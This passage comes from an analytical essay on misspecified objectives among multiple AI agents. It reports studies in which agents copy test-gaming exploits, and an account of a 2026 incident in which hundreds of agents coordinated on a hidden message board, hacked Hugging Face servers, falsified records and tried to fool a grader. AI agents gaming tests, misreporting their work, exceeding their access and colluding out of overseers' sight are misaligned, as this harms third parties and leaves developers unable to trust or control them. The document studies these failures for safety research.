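One of their examples has a shop, a customer and a system that recommends products. For groceries, all three want similar things, and the misalignment score is 0.09. For household goods, the score rises to 0.42, because the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the shop wants to clear its stock, and the recommender maximises the value of each order. Scores for each pair are more informative. The recommender's misalignment is 0.70 with the customer but only 0.25 with the shop, so a designer who tested the system only against the shop's wishes would miss most of the problem.

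The measure requires people to state whose goals they are counting, but the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose two sellers want high prices, eight customers want low ones, and each group's members agree among themselves. The misalignment of the whole group is 0.36, but it drops to zero if we leave out the customers. With 98 customers instead of eight, it falls to 0.04 because most randomly chosen pairs now consist of two customers, even though far more people are paying too much. The measure also describes goals rather than results. Bichler and colleagues' sellers wanted profit in both deployments, so it would give both the same score, even though consumers kept 15% of the surplus in one and 95% in the other. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores differences in power and captures only one moment.

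No formula can choose the standard, but asking who was responsible for what makes the choice easier. An *owner* is responsible for one agent's R_i, and may welcome high profits but reject how the agent earned them. If a company found private messages in which its agent agreed on minimum prices with other agents, it would have evidence of price-fixing, which is illegal in many countries. Under the rule that an intended objective excludes whatever its author would reject on seeing the consequences, the instruction to maximise profit was misspecified even for that company. If the agents only match public prices, the owner has less reason to object, and Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not cover such cases.

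A *system designer*, such as the operator of an online marketplace, is responsible for the rules under which the agents interact. If the operator wants competition and its rules produce monopoly prices, the system is misspecified from the operator's point of view, even though every seller is satisfied. The operator can also respond, for example by changing what the agents observe. The *public* has a legitimate interest too, but it usually specifies what it wants only through the law. When separate companies release agents into a market that nobody designed, it seems clearer to call the result a harmful conflict of interest and leave the remedy to regulators.

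System designers still have to decide what they want. Huang and colleagues gave three agents, A, B and C, the same job on one shared processor: a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 an hour and later ones $150. Each agent started with $180, just enough for its first stage at the low price, and received $500 for completing that stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to promote each other and finish their jobs, using up all the cheap hours and leaving B unable to afford to start.

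Huang and colleagues count this as a failure because two agents monopolised the resource. But if the agents had kept to the original order, none of them would have finished their jobs. All three would have completed their first stages after 18 hours, leaving only two hours at the lower price, too few for a second stage. At the higher price, a second stage would have cost $600, more than any of them had. Whether the alliance between A and C was a failure therefore depends on whether the designer wants completed jobs or wants every agent to get a turn.

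## How one agent's exploit spreads to others

The pricing agents and the agents that fought over a server affected one another by changing their shared environment. Agents that can read one another's work also copy it. This makes a flawed objective more dangerous in a group, because once one agent finds an *exploit* (a way to satisfy a grader without doing the intended task), the others can copy it.

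An exploit typically spreads through a shared record, such as a code repository or a library of past solutions. One agent finds the exploit and submits the result, the grader accepts it, and the system stores the submission in the record. Any agent that opens the record gets a method that works and sees that the system accepted it, which the agent may take as permission. If the agents compete for the same rewards, those that refuse to use the exploit fall behind.

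### A library of false proofs

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw all of this in a single run, which they published as a case study in September 2026. They had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates. They gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Some conjectures were simple and others were open problems. The agents could post on a bulletin board, message one another privately, and read a library of every accepted proof. The researchers instructed the agents not to try to get around the checks and told them that such attempts would earn no credit.

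According to the paper's timeline, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 472*, the agents had correctly solved 37 conjectures after 57 minutes, and then one of them found a flaw in the grader. The grader checked that a conjecture's text stayed the same, but not that it still meant the same thing, so an agent could prove something trivial in its place. Over the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the other 34. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents browsing the library for good techniques found the false proofs, figured out how they worked, and copied the method into their own notes.

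The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the exploit despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned peers, filed reports or stopped work in protest |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed, and kept working on real proofs |

Only 14% of the agents cheated, mainly because most never learned of the exploit. Of the 38 that learned of it, 14 (37%) used it.

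One whistleblower built a test that confirmed the flaw, chose not to exploit it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Efforts like this didn't stop the exploit. Nobody monitored the reports during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

Competition put honest agents at a disadvantage, because a conjecture closed to everyone else once one agent's proof was accepted. If the last 34 conjectures closed at a steady rate, an agent that needed 20 minutes for a real proof had only about a one in four chance of finishing before its problem closed. Several of the agents that turned to cheating had lost problems to false proofs while working on real ones. Another agent's reasoning had less to do with competition than with signs that cheating was allowed. It had watched peers cheat without consequence and concluded that the threat in its instructions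 "now appears to be a bluff".

The lock also limited the spread, because after 34 false proofs there was nothing left to exploit. Neither Clark nor The Next Web mentions a comparison run without the lock, so we can't tell whether it increased or reduced total cheating. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

### One accepted cheat

The DeepMind agents encountered the method, the grader's approval and the competition together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated these factors in 17 experiments, setting the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

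The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini. It takes ordinary programming problems and alters an expected answer in the tests, so that a function that should return 4, for example, has to return 5. Correct code then fails. Vaid instructed every agent not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass in a forbidden way. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models checked them without being told which condition each submission came from.

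Vaid counts 20,111 agents, but counts the same agent again for every round it worked. About 80% of them ran gpt-5.6-luna, and the figures below are for that model unless another is named.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment with planted records, showing agents one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. These agents weren't competing for a limited number of problems, so an exploit can spread widely without that pressure.

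In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given this sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases without it. The wording of the instructions therefore seems to have mattered more than being in a team. The sentence in effect gave the agents a second objective that conflicted with the rule against cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the other experiments, so those experiments measure how readily cheating spreads, not how often it begins.

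### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, by showing that the system tolerates what the instructions forbid. It may also supply a method, since every correct solution fails the faulty test and the cheat is working code that passes. Several of the experiments varied the signs of approval while keeping the cheat the same:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
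| --- | --- |
| No cheat, no sentence about acceptance | 6% |
| No cheat, but the sentence (agents working alone) | 44% |
| A cheat with no label and no sentence | 64% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, no sentence | 81% |
| A cheat with the sentence but no label | 88% |
| A cheat with both | 96% |

The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the larger differences suggest that both explanations are partly right. Approval without a method raised cheating from 6% to 44%, a method without approval raised it to 64%, and with both, nearly every agent cheated.

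The "accepted" label doesn't test the effect of permission alone, because an agent can infer from it both that the system tolerated the code and that the code works. In one experiment, Vaid kept the label but added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. The agent could still tell that the code passed the tests, but it no longer had any reason to think that cheating was allowed. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but most agents still copied without it.

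Other results also favour the method as the explanation. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed its own approach made almost no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 without it). The quality of the example did matter, as agents copied accepted cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

Evidence from inside a model is harder to interpret. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise statements that cheating on the tests is allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.49 when shown a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. Vaid presents this as a sign that acceptance registers as permission. But the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, and the margins of error overlap. Most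 of the rise therefore came from the cheat itself rather than its acceptance, though seeing a teammate break the rule may itself suggest that nobody enforces it.

A purchasing experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of permission, because models need no special method to break its rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models recommend suppliers under a regulation that favoured certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. Learning that a peer had escaped an audit reduced compliance significantly in only two models. Learning that a peer had been fined had a larger effect in the models that were sensitive to enforcement. With a small fine and unlikely audits, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. Other agents' experiences can change a model's behaviour without teaching it a technique, but learning that a peer had gone unpunished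 only weakly encouraged most of these models to break the rule.

A third influence may be that, without being told the test was faulty, some agents took a teammate's accepted code as a clue that the odd answer was the intended one. They would then have misunderstood the objective more than decided to ignore it. When Vaid added a note admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna.

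### Rejections and warnings

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. Vaid also replaced the automatic label with the judgement of a reviewer, another copy of gpt-5.6-luna, which read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

It isn't clear how much of that 34% the exposure caused. The experiment lacked a matching group that saw no cheat, and in the other experiments, agents with an empty record cheated at rates from 0% to 44%, depending largely on what they knew about acceptance. The code stayed visible after the reviewer rejected it, so every later agent could still read the method. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

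Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents exposed to one unlabelled cheat also cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two. The warning's placement also seems to matter. When an honest agent instead left a note above its own code in the record explaining why it had stopped, 78 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

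A chat warning was much less effective once the record showed approval. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labelled accepted. The method was also the same, so permission made a large difference here. Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work. That advice is sensible, though the experiment varied the label and not the timing. The advice also fits the DeepMind run, where the whistleblowers were warning about proofs that the library already listed as successes.

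Agents can be easier to protect against other kinds of influence. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) seeded groups of agents with ideas, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI, that came with a call to spread them. A short warning in an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, made it almost immune. Vaid's warnings, by contrast, came from a teammate. Vaid's agents also had a reason to ignore the warnings, since an agent that refuses the cheat fails the test, whereas an agent gives up nothing by ignoring a message about whales.

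### How far the habit travels

Vaid next tested whether agents that had seen a cheat would cheat on a different problem with a new, empty record. In the same conversation, 70% did, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, barely more than the 32% in the comparison group. The models' weights never changed, so the habit persisted mostly through the text of the earlier conversation, and starting a new conversation removed most of it. Whether a new conversation removes the habit depends on what the notes contain. The Next Web reports that the DeepMind agent that found the grader's flaw saved it in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs.

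The largest experiment tested how cheating spreads between agents that each see only part of a group. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the 64 honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

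On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although they had the same kind of planted cheater, so Vaid's evidence that cheating spreads through networks comes from a single programming problem. The neighbour comparison also doesn't rule out other causes. Some agents in the networks cheated before any neighbour had, and a separate experiment suggests that this is perhaps because seeing honest work fail can lead some agents to look for another way. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated in 14% of cases, compared with none when the record was empty.

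### When an exploit grows or dies out

Whether an exploit takes over a shared library of past solutions depends on how often honest work succeeds. To study this, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models on programming problems with a weak grader, and the models learned to make the grader report success whatever their code did. The researchers then gave these models' submissions to other models as examples of past solutions that had passed, and set those models new problems. In some experiments, the second model's passing submissions became the examples for a third model, and so on, so later models soon no longer saw the original cheat.

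A short calculation shows when the exploit should survive. Suppose each agent sees k past submissions, and a small share x of the library consists of exploits. The chance that an agent sees one is then about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent uses the exploit after seeing one example, and s the probability that an agent with only honest examples passes honestly. Of all attempts, about kxθ pass by the exploit and about s pass honestly. Exploits therefore make up roughly this share of what the next agents can see:

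(kθ / s) · x

The exploit spreads if kθ/s is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. For example, suppose each agent sees five submissions (k = 5) and adopts the exploit 10% of the time (θ = 0.1). If honest attempts pass 80% of the time (s = 0.8), the ratio is about 0.6, and an exploit that starts at 1% of the library shrinks. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time, the ratio is about 1.7 and the exploit grows, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat. The formula holds only while exploits are rare, and it assumes that agents don't invent the exploit themselves.

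The experiments broadly matched this. Across all the problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploit from one step to the next. On problems that a model normally failed at least half the time, the exploit persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one version became more common. Over six steps, the agents added comments to that version that presented the exploit as reasonable, and these comments became more frequent and more persuasive.

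The later version spread much more easily. When Hu and colleagues gave other models ten examples each, the open model Qwen3-235B used the later version in 87% of submissions, compared with 16% for the original. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 44% and 19%. No one had trained the agents in the chain to persuade anyone. Submissions that gave a good excuse were probably more likely to be copied, and the grader passed them all.

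The formula also helps explain why the effects elsewhere were so large. In Vaid's experiments, correct code always fails the faulty test, so s is close to zero and even a slight tendency to copy would be enough for the exploit to spread. The DeepMind agents found their exploit after solving 37 conjectures, when the remaining ones were presumably the hardest to solve honestly. In a team whose honest attempts usually pass, an exploit should spread much more slowly, and perhaps not at all.

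Exploits can spread through plans as well as copied code. Hu and colleagues had an exploit-trained model write plans for other models to carry out. Some of the plans included the exploit, which meant that a coding agent's own instructions, its R_i, told it to cheat, and the agents often followed them. With repeated revision, Llama-3.3-70B used the exploit on 41% of problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 14%, compared with almost none under a normal planner.

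Hu and colleagues also tested agents that assign work to others based on past results. Several chose the exploiting agent more often than an otherwise identical agent without the training, because its record of passing tests looked better. If agents share their submissions, these choices give them more exploits to copy. But when an agent merged solutions from several others, and at least one normal agent's solution had also passed, the exploit almost never reached the final version.

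### Which agents copy

Not every model copies the exploits it sees. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the OpenAI models tested copied the cheat. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking of models. Their agents saw ten examples from one of two exploit-trained models. The first model's exploit looked like a routine test-setup file, and the second's was a bare command with no obvious connection to the problem.

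| Model | Copied the setup file at once | Copied the bare command at once | Used an exploit after failing (setup-file examples) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 19% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 25% |

The last column covers only problems that the model failed on its first attempt. It then saw the test output and could try up to eight more times. GPT-5.5 looked immune on first attempts but used an exploit on a quarter of these problems, which a test limited to first attempts would have missed.

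The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used different model versions and instructions. Claude Opus 5 copied far less at once than Opus 4.7. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and permission to give up, while Hu and colleagues gave theirs neither. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026), an informal test by a developer, adds some evidence for recent Claude models. None of its 200 runs hardcoded an answer, although 80 of them had an approved hack of that kind in the code. These findings don't support a general ranking of AI developers.

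How agents learn about a peer's cheating also matters. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven software repairs whose tests contradicted the correct behaviour, and forbade them to change the tests. In 104 runs, agents read that a peer had changed the tests anyway, either without any penalty or with the change blocked and reversed. No agent edited the tests in these runs. In another 52 runs, agents read a forged message saying that a person in charge had authorised the edit. Agents made the edit in three of these, including two of the seven runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had a full set of editing tools.

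This suggests that permission matters more than example, though three edits are very few. It also differs sharply from Vaid's result for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the OpenAI models that copied accepted cheats. Zhang's agents read a description of what a peer had done, whereas Vaid's saw working code labelled as accepted. Zhang's agents also read that the tests were contradictory, and a similar admission reduced copying in Vaid's experiments. In most runs, the instructions added that a peer's unpunished behaviour doesn't count as authorisation, but the 30 runs without that clause had no edits either. Each model had at most seven runs per condition, and no edits in seven runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about a third.

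Zhang also let teams of three work on the same repairs with a shared message board and no planted information. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually inspected the code or test themselves before acting on it. Teams of three different models recognised the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol. Such checking protects a team from false claims, but an exploit that works passes the check. In July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they used exploits that other agents had posted on a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

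## How agents worked together to satisfy a grader: the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents working together toward a wrong objective. In the copying experiments, one agent had a working exploit and others reused it. The agents in this incident had no exploit they trusted, so hundreds of them spent days trying to develop one together.

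The main independent account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

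### A test that some agents could not pass

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the *flag*. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. Of those that later took part in the attack, about 95% ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

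Some of the tasks had no solution because the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included many flaws that nobody can exploit. It is hard to tell whether a given flaw is exploitable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the flaw is unexploitable in 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI reports that before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks (22%). OpenAI's figure may be lower because a correct flag could count as a correct answer however the agent had obtained it.

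An agent with an impossible task had no honest way to raise its score. If it recognised that the task was broken, reported this and stopped, it failed like any other agent without a flag. These agents dominated the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones, so at most about 15 of the other 700 came up.

### From a request for help to an attack

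On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw affected only output that the program threw away. It had noticed signs of other agents at work and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May. In July, OpenAI erased an earlier message board while rebuilding a system that the agents had overloaded, but did not grasp the board's significance. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the overload did not know how extensive it was.

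On 10 July, agents gained access to accounts at Hugging Face, and the next day they broke into its servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board joined in, and about 700 took part overall. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, after agents had also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems.

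### What the agents were trying to achieve

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They already had the answers to the test when they attacked Hugging Face, so stealing them was not the reason for the attack.

They held back because of what they believed about the grader. Some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and reject a flag that they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. There were therefore three different objectives:

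| Objective | What it required | How an agent with an impossible task could pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The written instructions | The flag, obtained through the specified flaw | It couldn't |
| The grader OpenAI used | The flag | By submitting the calculated flag |
| The grader the agents imagined | The flag, and a record showing that it came from the specified flaw | By making a cheat look legitimate |

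OpenAI's grader was misspecified in a common way, because it would have passed an agent that cheated. But the agents were trying to satisfy the grader they imagined, which took far more work and did far more damage than satisfying the real one would have. An agent that knew how the real grader worked could have submitted its flag and stopped, and would have had no reason to access another company's systems. OpenAI reports that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

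This complicates the usual advice to make graders stricter, because the agents already thought their grader was strict. They had no honest way to pass, so they targeted the check itself. Wijk and colleagues describe three broad approaches: replacing an impossible target with one that an agent could solve, changing the record of what an agent had done, and interfering with the grading. Many agents also considered themselves "poisoned", because their records already showed the calculated flag and they expected the grader to disqualify them for it.

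The agents hoped that data at Hugging Face, including records of earlier attempts at such tests, would reveal how the grader worked. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 as interested in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. When it chose one main motive for each agent, that motive was understanding the grader for about 60% and getting solutions or records for roughly 30%.

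OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap, since an agent could want the same records for either purpose. But OpenAI reports that most agents already had the correct flag and many continued the attack days after finding it. Their persistence is easier to explain if they wanted information about the grader.

### What the group added

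Each agent had its own task and its own score. In credit-assignment terms, the rewards were purely local, so no agent was rewarded for another's success. The agents nevertheless organised themselves as if they shared a reward.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it its notes, and the new agent began to assign work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

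The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, such as naming an owner for a file and letting others veto a change. In one case, a file vanished while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. But the rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan before going ahead. Others overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause.

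The group learned some things that no single agent could have learned alone. Grading began only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so no agent could observe its own grading. But one agent could submit and arrange for the others to learn something about what happened next. This is how the agents discovered part of the command that started the grader. They also built solvable versions of many impossible targets, though the investigators never saw them get one accepted in place of the original. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of these milestones alone. However, the agents found no general way to fool the grader in the period studied, and it is unclear how much of their coordination helped rather than distracted them.

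### Agents that risked their own score

An agent that volunteered to experiment on the grader could fail its own task as a result, and only the other agents could use what it found. Other experiments could crash the volunteer or destroy its only copy of the target. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to take part. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. In its reasoning, the agent said its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but it decided to honour its earlier promise.

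If each agent had cared only about its own score, it would have had no reason to volunteer. Volunteering is less striking in agents that considered themselves poisoned, because they believed they had already lost most or all of their chance of passing. One of them concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Even then, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to spend its remaining effort on others. This agent also had a very large budget left, and other agents were still looking for ways to undo the poisoning, so it may have given up a real chance of passing.

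A small amount of concern for others is enough to produce such choices in a large group. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing if it doesn't volunteer, and none if it does. Its experiment would raise the chance of each of n other agents by g. If it values another agent's pass at a fraction a of its own, it should volunteer when

a · n · g > p

If the experiment raised each of 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point, it would produce three extra passes on average. An agent giving up a 10% chance of passing would volunteer to run it if it valued another agent's pass at more than a thirtieth of its own. With only three other agents, it would have to value each of their passes more than three times as highly as its own. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a disposition with little effect in a small team could have a large effect among hundreds of agents.

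Not every agent made this choice. The one that first proposed experiments on the grader prepared an ambitious version, then deleted it minutes before submitting. It estimated that the experiment would help its own task in less than 5% of cases and put the task at risk in perhaps more than 20%. The investigators also noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit trades, but they found that agents preferred work that would help their own tasks.

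### Knowing that the attack was out of bounds

The agents did not mistake the attack for part of the assignment. In the records investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that their own or others' actions were unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was allowed. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed. The board had become an authority on what was permissible, although its members had no right to permit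 any of this.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the records found three to six agents that considered doing so, but they reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. In the DeepMind run, by contrast, most agents that learned of the exploit refused to use it, and some filed reports.

Part of this contrast probably reflects which agents found the board. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents were unlikely to discover it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that found it were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The investigators' records cover agents that used the board, but include no comparison group of agents that had impossible tasks and never found it. We therefore can't tell how much the board made agents behave worse and how much it brought together agents that were already misbehaving.

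### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dates from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that, apart from the removals marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

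The investigators estimate that their records from that period cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, and traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

But many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarise them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, such as missing a large part of the data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators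 could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but they may have missed subtler ones.

These problems matter less for the number of messages and the existence of the group experiments, which many consistent records support. They matter more for the findings about the 100 agents' motives, which rest on one AI model's labels that the investigators had no time to check in detail. The difference between 97 agents and 21 is probably meaningful, but a difference of a few agents would not be.

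### Why they did it

The simplest explanation, that OpenAI set a flawed test and the agents pursued its objective literally, accounts for only part of their behavior. The concentration on unsolved tasks and the lack of any reward for stopping support it. The impossible tasks explain why so many agents were stuck, but not why they responded by attacking a grader they had imagined. Agents that took the written instructions literally would have accepted failure, because the instructions ruled out every other route, and agents that pursued the actual score literally would have submitted the calculated flag.

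A learned drive to satisfy graders explains this behavior better. The agents studied how they would be scored and kept working when they thought a correct answer would not be enough. The investigators found that when agents considered falsifying their records, they wanted to fool the automated grader, not people. Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and grading code became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents increasingly turned to such methods when their proper tools were missing or broken, a situation that resembles being stuck on an impossible task.

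This evidence fits the more controlled findings on reward-seeking, but it shows only that the behaviour and the rewards occurred together. Some agents also gave up their own chance of a passing score, which a drive to earn one for themselves can't explain.

Working together in this way seems to require a disposition to help peers. Agents shared discoveries freely, passed on their notes as their runs were ending, and described some of their experiments as altruistic. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents are meant to work together. The Cooperative AI Foundation emphasises training in which agents carry out an orchestrator's orders, which suggests that some agents that joined the attack may have been deferring rather than helping. One reasoned that it "should obey collective". Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour,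 25 did so partly because another agent had assigned them work or as part of a division of labour, while 21 showed a wish to help peers or strengthen the group.

These explanations are compatible, and a combination of them fits the evidence best. The impossible tasks left agents stuck, reward-seeking directed them towards the grader, and helpfulness or deference led them to turn separate attempts into a joint project. This combination also led agents to pursue aims that nobody had given them. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and credentials because the group might find them useful. If this account is right, better tasks alone would remove what prompted this behaviour, but agents would still be disposed to it.

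Experiments could test this, for example by giving the same model the same tasks but telling it truthfully that only the flag counts, or by removing the other agents. Wijk and colleagues could not run these experiments because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident, even for its own researchers.

### The wiki incident

An earlier episode suggests that agents can start working together in this way without a hacking test. In September 2026, Reuters reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agents' assignments as ordinary, harmless web searches. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the agents used the wiki to trade answers on a timed test. According to Willison, the first posts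 appeared on 24 May and about 13,000 of the edits were made in the week from 16 June, after which activity stopped almost completely.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI acknowledged the agents were its own. The company told Reuters, however, that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Researchers also think that the message board agents were a separate group from those in the July attack. Fortune (2026) notes that the message board agents had permission to use the web, whereas those in the July attack had to escape their restrictions first.

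The comparison weakens the idea that impossible tasks were essential, since agents on the wiki were exchanging answers to questions that evidently could be answered. However, a time limit may have created similar pressure, because an agent that runs out of time is also stuck. The agents' motives are less clear. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* explains that the researchers had only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, so an agent that posted an answer might have been helping others, hoping for answers in return, or following an example on the page.

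## Why behaviour often fails to reveal a wrong objective

Reading more of the agents' posts on DseWiki might not have revealed their motives, because agents with different objectives can behave identically. One bad result can be enough to show that an objective is wrong, as it was when the compiler accepted invalid programs. A search that finds no bad results is harder to interpret. Four arguments suggest that it is weaker evidence of a correct objective than it seems, and each leaves open a different way to address the problem.

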